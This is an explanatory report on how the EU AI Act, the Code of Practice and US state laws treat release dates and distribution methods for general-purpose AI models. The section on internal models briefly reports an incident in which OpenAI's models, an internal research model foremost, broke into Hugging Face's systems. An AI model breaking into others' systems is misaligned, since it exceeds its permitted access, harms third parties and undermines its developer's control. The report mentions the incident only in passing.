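# Release dates and distribution methods as required disclosures for general-purpose AI models

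## Models, weights and the rules that ask how a model was released

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions, and other companies can build it into their products. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as a file for anyone to download. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to document "the date of release and methods of distribution" of each such model, and some US state laws also call for release information. The EU text covers both items in one line of a long list, but they matter because the way a model reaches users largely determines what its developer can do about it after release.

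### What weights are

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers. A language model, for instance, turns text into numbers, combines these with other, stored numbers through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and arrives at a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The stored numbers are the model's weights, and they start out random. During training, a program works through a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. At the end, the developer has files containing billions of weights, along with the comparatively short code that runs the model. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights.

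Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the files costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model, study it, train it further and pass it on without the developer's permission or knowledge. Ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to cope with the largest models, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), but people can rent the necessary computers from a cloud company, so the hardware limit is mostly a matter of money.

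When someone uses a hosted model, their phone or software sends a request over the internet to a server, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The weights stay on the server. Since every request passes through the host's machines, the host can keep records, refuse some requests, replace the model with a corrected version or close an account. The developer has no such control over a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues call open releases irreversible because a website can take a file down but can't delete the copies that people have already made.

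Weights can also become available without any decision to release them. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones, and possibly worse, because companies usually keep the most capable models private. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

### The range of access

Several arrangements lie between a model file that never leaves the company and one that anyone can download. The now-common view of these arrangements as a scale goes back to Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models. Solaiman examined generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software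 send requests to a hosted model. More open access lets outsiders audit and research a system more thoroughly, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control.

At the closed end, outsiders may not even know that the model exists. Other closed models are publicly known, and Solaiman's examples include Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, then Google's sister company. Hosted access gives people an app or a web page where they can usually do little more than type something in and read the output. An API lets them build the model into their own programs, and some APIs also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's examples while the weights remain on the host's servers.

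Developers also decide who can access a model, whether it is hosted or downloadable. They can open a hosted model to the public or only to a few research groups they have vetted, and they can ask people to apply before downloading weights. Solaiman calls restricting access in this way gating. Gating works fairly well for hosted models because the developer can revoke access later, but for downloadable models it depends on everyone with access keeping the files to themselves. Solaiman judged it unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models, though still of some use as a barrier.

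Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes movement along the scale more than a place on it. Solaiman sorted systems by how they were first released, so GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps during 2019, counts as staged even though anyone can download it today. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 began as a hosted service and gained an API seven months later. A description of how a company distributes its model is therefore true as of a particular date, which is a good reason to ask for the date and the method together.

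A later version of the scale, which Bengio and colleagues adapted from Bommasani, leaves out staged release, makes fine-tuning through an API a separate level and divides the open end into three levels. The table below uses their levels and examples, except for GPT-J, which is Solaiman's example.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Who has the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | The developer | Flamingo (Google) |
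| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | The host | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | The host | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their own needs | The host | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | Anyone | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also examine how the developer trained the model, within the licence | Anyone | BLOOM (BigScience) |
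| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | Anyone | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

People often call everything in the first four rows "closed". The word describes the weights fairly, but it covers both a model that nobody outside the company has ever used and one that millions of people use every day.

### Open-weight and open-source

Most downloadable models are more accurately called "open-weight" than "open source", although newspapers and companies often use "open source" for any model that can be downloaded. Open-source software normally comes with its source code, under a licence that places few conditions on people who use or change it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep back the training data and training code. Without these, nobody else can reproduce the model or fully check what went into it. The licence may also restrict use. Bengio and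 colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which Meta released under restrictive conditions, with code for running them but none for training them.

Writers disagree about which models count as fully open. Solaiman classified BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers, as fully open because its makers had released and documented all the components. Bengio and colleagues later put it one level lower because its licence restricts some uses. Solaiman considered what people can obtain, while Bengio and colleagues also considered what people may lawfully do with it.

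Control over a model depends mostly on who has the weights. A restrictive licence gives the developer grounds to complain or sue, but it doesn't stop a downloaded model from running. The EU lists have separate entries for methods of distribution and the licence. The licence also matters because the Act exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork.

### Who and what the AI Act covers

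The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. A chatbot is a system that combines a model, which produces the answers, with an interface, user accounts and perhaps a search tool. The rules on general-purpose models apply to the model within the system. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of downstream systems. This applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so the choice between an API and a download doesn't affect whether a model qualifies. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

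"Significant generality" is hard to measure. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, therefore added a number in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As an indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the total as

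training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. By this rule a model with 8 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens comes to about 10^23 operations. The guidelines don't bind anyone in law, but they do tell developers how the Commission reads the Act and intends to enforce it.

The Act itself sets a second threshold, a hundred times higher. Above 10^25 training operations, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A model with 120 billion weights trained on 14 trillion tokens would just cross that threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission and take on further safety and security duties, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The amount of computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a developer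 can estimate it before training ends, when most tests of ability can't yet be used.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A downstream provider is a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system, such as a software firm that uses a bought-in language model to run a customer-service chatbot. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that modify a model significantly take on the duties of a model provider, while those that make only minor changes don't.

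The Commission alone supervises model providers, through its AI Office. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

### The line in Annexes XI and XII

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep two sets of documentation. Annex XI lists the contents of the set for the AI Office and the member states' competent authorities, and Annex XII lists the contents of the set for downstream providers. Point 1(c) of both annexes is "the date of release and methods of distribution".

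The neighbouring entries are also largely the same. Each annex requires the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its architecture and number of parameters (the weights and other learned numbers), the formats of its inputs and outputs, and its licence. The authorities' version also covers the design choices behind the training process, the computing power used for training and the energy the model consumes. The downstream version is more practical and covers, for example, the software versions and technical tools that a company needs to integrate the model. According to *Recital 101*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the downstream version is needed because downstream providers must understand a model well both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties.

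Neither the Annex XI documentation nor the Annex XII information is public. Providers must draw up the Annex XI documentation and keep it current, but they hand it over only when an authority asks, and the authority must keep it confidential. The Commission's list of documents for providers to submit to the AI Office includes notifications of models with systemic risk and reports of serious incidents, but not the Annex XI file. Providers give the Annex XII information to companies that intend to integrate the model, subject to protection for trade secrets. Article 53 does require providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Journalists and academics who want to know when and how a model was released must rely on what the developer chooses to disclose, or on some other law.

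Developers were recording model dates before any law required it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents to accompany a trained model, with its date among the basic details at the top. Many developers adopted the format voluntarily.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation altered Annexes I and VIII and added Annex XIV, all of which concern AI systems and the bodies that certify them, but it did not change Annexes XI and XII. It also did not postpone anything for model providers, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Commission could still change the wording at point 1(c) without another full round of legislation, because Article 53 empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, unless the European Parliament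 or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

The amendment addressed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that explains how providers can meet their duties. The code's chapter on transparency contains a Model Documentation Form with separate fields for dates and for distribution channels. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities assume at the outset that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. The preamble to the amending regulation confirms that codes of practice give no such presumption and describes them as having "limited legal effect". Providers who follow neither a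 code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

Before July 2026, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. The amending regulation removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the preamble, providers should be able to rely on a code that passes. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code.

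## The release date: what it fixes and why it can be hard to state

Annexes XI and XII mention a single date of release, but the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for two. The "Release date" is the day the model "was first released through any distribution channel", and the "Union market release date" is the day the provider placed it on the EU market.

The release date and the EU market date differ whenever a company launches a model elsewhere and lets Europeans use it later. Article 3 of the Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The Act does not define "release", and the form adds only the words about distribution channels. A university that publishes a model's weights purely for research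 has released it, but the model may have no EU market date if no commercial activity is involved.

### What counts as placing a model on the EU market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which contain the 10^23 threshold, give nine examples of placing on the market. In four of them, the provider supplies a copy of the model by including it in a software library or package, uploading it to a public repository for download, handing over a physical copy, or copying it onto a customer's own machines. In another four, people use the model through an API, a cloud computing service, a chatbot on a web page or a mobile app. In the remaining example, a company uses a model for its own internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The examples don't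 settle every case, and the Commission wants each case assessed on its facts.

The first of these events sets the date. A company that opens an API to Europeans in March and publishes the weights in June placed the model on the market in March, and publishing the weights doesn't create a second date. For a model released as a download, the date should be when the files are uploaded, regardless of when anyone first downloads them.

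The release date is harder to state when another company brings the model to the EU. Suppose a developer supplies its model to a software firm in the EU, which spends a year building a product around it. The developer placed the model on the market when it first supplied the firm, a year before the public saw the product. If the firm is outside the EU, the model enters the EU market only when the firm launches its product there. The model's release date is then the date of that launch, which the developer may not know about.

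The developer is still the provider in that case, with all a provider's duties, unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover building the model into products meant for the EU. If a customer launches in Europe despite the exclusion, the customer becomes the provider of the model. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. In practice, a developer that wants to choose its own EU release date has to write the exclusion into its contracts as well as turn European customers away.

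### What the EU date decides

The date a model is placed on the EU market determines when its provider must comply. Under *Article 111*, providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. For newer models, the duties apply from the day of placing, so two similar models launched a week apart in the summer of 2025 can have compliance dates two years apart.

The Commission also doesn't require providers of the older models to retrain them or make them unlearn material where this isn't possible for past actions, where information about the training data no longer exists, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training content. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's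 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

For models with systemic risk, most of the further deadlines come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must complete a full assessment of a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market. By the day they do so, they must also give the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, its safety test results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

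If the AI Office considers that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead with the release and any information about material changes in the wider systemic risk landscape. The test results can be left for the full report. A model can therefore be on sale in Europe for three weeks before the AI Office receives the evidence behind the company's judgement.

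Post-market monitoring starts on the same day and continues until the company stops making the model available. The Code's suggested methods include collecting users' feedback and watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Signatories also keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before the release date, whether or not they have signed the Code, unless they qualify for the Act's open-source exemption.

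An early release date can also make it easier for a model to serve as a "safe reference model" under the Code. Signatories have fewer duties for a new model that is about as safe as a reference model. For example, they don't have to publish a summarised Model Report. Normally the reference model must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 is exempt from these conditions if the signatory knows its characteristics well and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. An early date isn't enough on its own, because the two models' benchmark scores and known design differences must also support the comparison.

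### Notification can come before there is a model

A provider may have to notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk long before releasing it. Article 52 of the Act allows at most two weeks after the model meets the 10^25 threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies have to plan training at this scale and reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission says in its guidelines that it expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they begin the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it.

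Providers with a lower estimate have to keep counting. The total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and the computation used to produce non-public synthetic data (training material that other AI models generate). A model planned at 9 × 10^24 operations needs only another 10^24 to reach the threshold. It isn't entirely clear how long the counting lasts. Recital 111 of the Act refers to work that improves a model "prior to deployment", but the guidelines call for monitoring throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. On the Commission's reading, a model could reach the threshold, and its provider could have to notify the Commission, months after customers began using it.

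### An invented timeline

Suppose a US company has signed the Code and is planning its first model above the threshold. In the table, business days are Monday to Friday, including public holidays.

| Date | Event | Deadline or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company approves a training plan of 3.0 × 10^25 operations | It must notify the Commission by 25 January |
| 25 January | It notifies the Commission | It must confirm its safety framework by 22 February |
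| 1 February | The large pre-training run begins | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 1 June | Ten selected US firms get a paid preview through a private API | Probably the release date |
| 5 July | The API opens to customers in the EU | Union market release date; Model Report due, or by 26 July with an interim report; monitoring begins; documentation kept until at least 5 July 2037 |
| 4 October | The company publishes the weights | No new EU date; Model Report probably needs updating first |

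The safety framework is the company's general plan for assessing and managing systemic risks across its models. Signatories must confirm it within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Four weeks after 25 January is 22 February, and two weeks before 5 July is 21 June, so the February deadline applies. The AI Office must have access to the framework within five business days of confirmation, so by 1 March at the latest. The Code also requires a framework review at least every 12 months, counted from the placing of the model, so the company must complete one by 5 July 2028. The delayed Model Report is due by 26 July, 15 business days after the model is placed on the market.

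The January deadline is not certain, because the guidelines don't specify whose knowledge counts. If the company's engineers had already worked out the figure and reserved the chips in December, the Commission could argue that the company knew then and that the two weeks had run out before the board met.

The preview on 1 June is the most doubtful entry. The form's examples of distribution channels include enterprise-specific arrangements and subscription access through an API, so a release needn't be open to the public. A preview for ten paying firms that use the model in their work fits those examples fairly well. If the firms had received the model only to test it and report faults, the preview would look more like a stage of development, and 5 July would be the better release date. The cautious course is to enter 1 June and keep a note of what happened on each date.

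That choice has little effect while the model stays out of the EU, because the EU deadlines run from the Union market date. But if one of the ten firms were in Germany, the preview would probably count as placing the model on the EU market, and the Model Report would be due on 1 June. A US firm could also bring the deadline forward by building the model into a product and launching it in the EU on 14 June. Unless the developer had clearly excluded the EU market, it would have placed the model there on that date, three weeks before its own planned launch, and the Model Report would be due the same day.

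Publishing the weights in October doesn't change either date, because customers already had access, but the company may have to update its Model Report first. Under the Code, signatories must do so when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. If the reason is "a deliberate change to a model", they must finish the update and a new full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. Publishing the same weights arguably doesn't change the model. However, the Code lists release and distribution strategies among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a company that had justified its July launch partly by its control over the API would need a new justification. Finishing the update before 4 October would be safer.

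### Later versions keep the old date

Developers often launch an improved version as a new model, with a new name or number. The Commission, however, considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Fine-tuning for programming, adding tools or replacing a hosted model with a corrected version therefore does not change the EU release date. The model available through an API in December may behave quite differently from the version launched in July, although the date on the form is still July.

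The form partly allows for this. Under the model's name, the provider lists the publicly available versions that the documentation covers, and the document has its own version number and date of last update. But all the versions share one pair of date fields, so the form doesn't record when each came out. For models with systemic risk, the Model Report fills some of the gap, since signatories attach a changelog, a version number and a date to every update. They must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable one will follow within a month.

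There is a good case for the broad definition, because a provider can't escape its duties or start a fresh set of paperwork by renaming a model, and it has to keep the documentation current for as long as the model is in use. But the definition also makes the release date less informative with every update and gives providers a reason to keep building on an old base. The Commission's guidelines apply the transition period to older models throughout their lifecycle, so a model launched in July 2025 and updated many times since appears to keep its August 2027 deadline.

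EU transition rules are stricter for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications, than for general-purpose models. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that the release date of the first unit decides whether a high-risk system gets a grace period, and that a significant design change ends that period. The transition rule for general-purpose models has no similar condition.

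It isn't always clear whether a model is new or a version of an existing one. The Commission mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the merging of several models' weights as techniques that blur the distinction. A provider that distils a small model from its flagship could plausibly describe it as a version of the flagship or as a separate model, and the EU date would depend on which description it used.

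It is easier to tell whether a model counts as new, with its own release date, when there has been a new large pre-training run, and usually also when another company has modified the model. For modifications by another company, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the invented model above, that would be more than 10^25 operations. A company that exceeds that threshold becomes the provider of a new model with its own release date. Most modifications use far less computation, and the Commission acknowledges that few currently meet the test.

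### Models that never leave the company

A developer may also keep a model permanently for its own use. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such a model may still fall under the AI Act. The question became pressing after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš also connects the question to the growing use of AI systems to develop their successors, much of which happens inside companies.

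The Commission's ninth example supports this view. If a company in the EU screened job applicants with a model it had never offered to anyone, it would be affecting people's rights and would have placed the model on the market the day the screening began. The form would then have a Union market date but, on a literal reading, no release date, because the model hadn't gone through any distribution channel. If the company later sold access to the model, the model's Union market date would be earlier than its release date, the reverse of what one would expect.

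Developers can argue from the wording of the Act that using a model internally doesn't count as making it available. Making a model available means supplying it, and a company that uses its own model isn't supplying anyone in the ordinary sense. Developers can also point to the exclusion for research and prototyping in Article 3. A model that researchers only run experiments on seems clearly outside the Act. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is much harder to classify, since the company might be unable to provide the chatbot without it. The same internal model may be used for both.

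The duty to notify is uncertain here too. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, without mentioning release. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and the Commission's guidelines on who had to notify in August 2025 refer to companies training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A company could therefore claim that it never planned to do so and did not have to notify the Commission. That claim would be hard to defend if the company used the model as in the ninth example.

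### Release dates in US state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report on their website before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report includes the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The report is public, whereas the EU form is confidential.

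SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the invented model with 3 × 10^25 would fall outside it. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the model were above the threshold, the June preview would count as deployment to firms that used the model for their own business, but not to firms that had it mainly for testing. The statute doesn't define the release date, so a developer that deploys first to a few customers and later to everyone could still defend either day as the release date.

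California requires developers to publish a report for each new model and each substantially modified version of an existing one, so a major update can produce a new public date where the EU form would keep the old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified." Purely internal use isn't deployment, because no third party has access, so it requires no transparency report. But developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

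## The distribution method: what must be stated and which duties depend on it

California's transparency report must include a release date but doesn't have to describe how the developer distributes the model. The AI Act requires both, but its only wording on distribution is "methods of distribution", which a provider could read as calling for a single word such as "API". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, drafted by a group led by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), includes a form with several fields for distribution methods.

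### Channels and levels of access

The *Model Documentation Form* has two versions of the distribution field. In the version for authorities, the provider lists every method by which it has made the model available in the EU. For each method, it gives the level of access and a link to information about how to get access, if available. In the version for downstream providers, it lists only the methods by which they can obtain the model, without links or access levels.

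The form's examples of channels include software suites, APIs, programming tools, apps for particular devices, firmware (the software built into a device) and open-source repositories. Its two examples of access levels are "weights-level access" and "black-box access". With black-box access, people can send the model an input and read the output, but they can't inspect or copy the model. If a company sells a model through ten black-box channels and then adds a public repository, the repository matters more than the other ten entries because the company no longer decides who runs the model or how.

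Some arrangements don't fit either description well. Customers who fine-tune a model through an API change its behaviour without holding the weights. A phone with a built-in model stores the weights, but the manufacturer may have encrypted them. The form doesn't define its terms, so a careful provider would add a sentence explaining the arrangement.

The authorities' list of channels covers only the EU, but the release date can come from a channel anywhere. In the invented timeline, the paid preview for US firms on 1 June sets the release date but doesn't appear in the list, so an official would see a June date and no channel that explains it. The list also doesn't show when each channel opened. However, signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes, and they must keep earlier versions until ten years after placing the model on the market. An official could compare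 the dated versions to work out roughly when the company began to offer the weights.

### Hashes and web addresses

Another field covers "model authenticity", meaning evidence of where a model comes from and that it is genuine. For a downloadable model, this can be a secure hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. An official who finds a copy on a server can calculate its hash and compare it with the one on the form.

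A matching hash identifies the file, but a mismatch doesn't prove much about who developed the model. The hash changes if someone fine-tunes the model or compresses the weights to fit a smaller computer, even though the original developer did nearly all the work.

For a hosted model, the evidence can be the web address where customers' software sends requests. The address shows whose service it is, but it is weaker evidence than a hash because the host can change the model served there without customers noticing.

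Only authorities receive the authenticity field. This is a little odd for hashes, because a company that downloads a copy of the model from a third party has good reason to check the file. The provider can publish the hash anyway, and the Code encourages signatories to consider making some or all of their documentation public.

### Who receives the information

Signatories give downstream providers the part of the documentation meant for them without waiting to be asked. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory has 14 days to supply it, barring exceptional circumstances. Signatories also publish contact details for such requests. Downstream providers who believe a model provider is breaking the rules can now report it to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts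 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office receives the authorities' part only on request. Under the Code, its request must state a legal basis and purpose and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. An authority investigating a recruitment tool, for example, could learn whether the tool's maker had been able to obtain and alter the model's weights.

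Companies outside the Code can disclose less. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek, both makers of downloadable models, is listed as a signatory on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. These companies don't have to use the form, and neither annex mentions links, access levels or hashes. Annex XI also requires its contents only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", a qualification that Annex XII lacks.

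### Why the method affects the risk

*Recital 110* of the Act gives the legal reason for collecting this information. It links systemic risk to a model's capabilities and reach, and lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the other factors that influence that risk. The distribution method affects whether guardrails can be removed, because people who hold the weights can train away a model's refusals and leave out any filters.

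A recital explains the law but doesn't impose duties. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets the duties for signatories. Appendix 1.3.3 repeats the recital's point about release strategies and adds the model's vulnerability to theft and its number of users. Under Measure 5.1, signatories must choose safeguards that suit the release and distribution strategy and can withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning.

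An output filter, which checks each answer before the user sees it, works on a hosted model because the host runs it, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A company that publishes weights therefore has to rely on safeguards within the model, such as trained refusals or the removal of dangerous material from the training data. The list of channels lets the AI Office quickly see whether the safeguards in a Model Report could work for the way the company distributes the model. The Code also counts staging access as a safeguard.

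A newer rule draws a similar distinction. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended this use or failed to take reasonable steps against it. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that keeps control through a platform or web interface may need ways to follow and report misuse. When users get round the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The ban covers systems, whereas the form covers models, but under the ban a provider that gives up control may have a lighter duty to take corrective measures afterwards, though it must still take adequate preventive measures.

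### Counting users

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria listed in Annex XIII, which include the training data, the model's autonomy and the number of business and end users. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes this once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion with no threshold. Passing 10,000 business users therefore doesn't by itself give a model systemic-risk status, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria.

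A host can look up its number of business users in its customer database, because businesses open accounts before they use an API. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It recommends counting those who send the model more than a set number of requests in a period such as a month. Hosts probably track this already and can separate out EU users fairly easily. Counting only API accounts, however, can badly understate reach, since one account may belong to a company whose app has a million users.

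People who download a model don't have to register with its developer, and the file doesn't send back usage data. Röttger and colleagues rejected download counts, likes on Hugging Face and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as substitutes for user counts. None of these shows how many people in the EU use a model in a given month, or when use has fallen below a threshold. A bank may download a model once and give 50,000 employees access to it, while an automated test may download the same file every night without anyone using the model.

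Annex XIII adds to the difficulty by counting the businesses that have access to a model, whether or not they use it. A model in a public repository is available to every business in Europe. One could argue that it has no registered business users, since none registered with the developer, or that it has as many as the repository has business accounts, but neither number would be a good measure of actual use.

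Some use of downloadable models can still be counted, because many people reach these models through companies that host copies and know their users. Röttger and colleagues proposed that every host with more than a certain number of users, whatever the company's size, report monthly user numbers for each model. This would include models developed by other companies and services open only to a company's own staff. The enforcement authority would add up the numbers. Röttger and colleagues left out people who run a model only for themselves, because they expected this group to be small compared with a threshold of perhaps millions of users and thought making individuals report was impractical. They didn't address whether the Act allows such a reporting duty. This may be the largest obstacle, because a company that merely hosts someone else's model isn't normally its provider under the Act.

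### The open-source exemption

Some providers don't have to document their distribution methods or release dates. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of certain open-source models from preparing documentation for authorities, giving information to downstream providers and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative. The July 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged. The European Commission explains the conditions in its guidelines, which contain most of the examples below.

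| Condition | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Requiring credit for the developer; requiring people to share modified versions on the same terms | Research or non-commercial use only; a ban on passing the model on; an extra licence above a certain number of monthly users |
| Payment | Optional paid support; an optional premium version | Free use for academics but fees for companies; compulsory support contracts; access only through the provider's own website, with fees or advertising |
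| Public information | Weights, architecture and usable instructions, with the model's capabilities and limitations | Weights without the information people need to use or modify them |

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider may verify users' identities for security reasons but may not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. If the provider collects personal data in exchange for access, the Commission treats this like payment unless the data are used only for the model's security.

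Safety restrictions are harder to judge. The guidelines rule out almost every restriction on use, but permit proportionate ones for applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence that lists forbidden uses, like BLOOM's, would have to rely on that exception, and each prohibition would need to be justified under it.

The provider doesn't have to publish its training data or training code, so the Act's idea of open source is closer to "open-weight with a permissive licence" than to stricter definitions. The information it must publish also doesn't include the release date or the methods of distribution. An exempt provider can leave the whole form blank, and an official who requests the documentation may find none.

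The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act's preamble. Open models can help research and economic growth, and models with public weights, architecture and usage information are already highly transparent. The transparency argument works well for the main distribution channel, since anyone can find a public repository and see that it offers the weights. It is weaker for other parts of the documentation, because the weights don't reveal how much energy the training used, why the developer made particular design choices, or whether the developer sold the model through a private API for six months before publishing it. The Commission accepts the same objection for training data. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about either.

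Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption under any licence. A developer that wants to rely on the exemption therefore still has to estimate its model's training compute, even if it never reports the figure.

### When signatories can stop protecting weights

The Code requires signatories to protect the weights of models with systemic risk from theft. They must keep a register of every device that stores a copy, encrypt the files and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. These precautions must at least stop disloyal insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code makes exceptions for models whose weights are public and for models less capable than one whose weights are public.

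The duty to secure a model ends when its weights become publicly available for download. For secrecy, this is hard to dispute, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. But the company may also hold unpublished versions, such as a more capable successor or a version without refusal training. The Code's glossary applies the word "model" to the relevant version or versions, so the better reading is that the company must keep protecting the unpublished ones. Some of the Code's security measures also guard against sabotage, which can still matter after publication because the company may run the same model for API customers. Those customers could suffer if someone altered the company's copy, even if an untouched copy was available elsewhere.

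A signatory is also exempt from securing a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The argument is that the marginal risk from theft is small, because criminals can already download a better model for free.

That argument depends on what "inferior" means. A model can be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at virology, and the Code doesn't specify whether an inferior model must be worse at everything that matters for systemic risk. By contrast, when signatories compare a new model with a safe reference model, none of the new model's relevant benchmark scores may be higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Since the Code calls for interpretation in light of systemic risk, a signatory would have a stronger case if it compared each dangerous ability separately.

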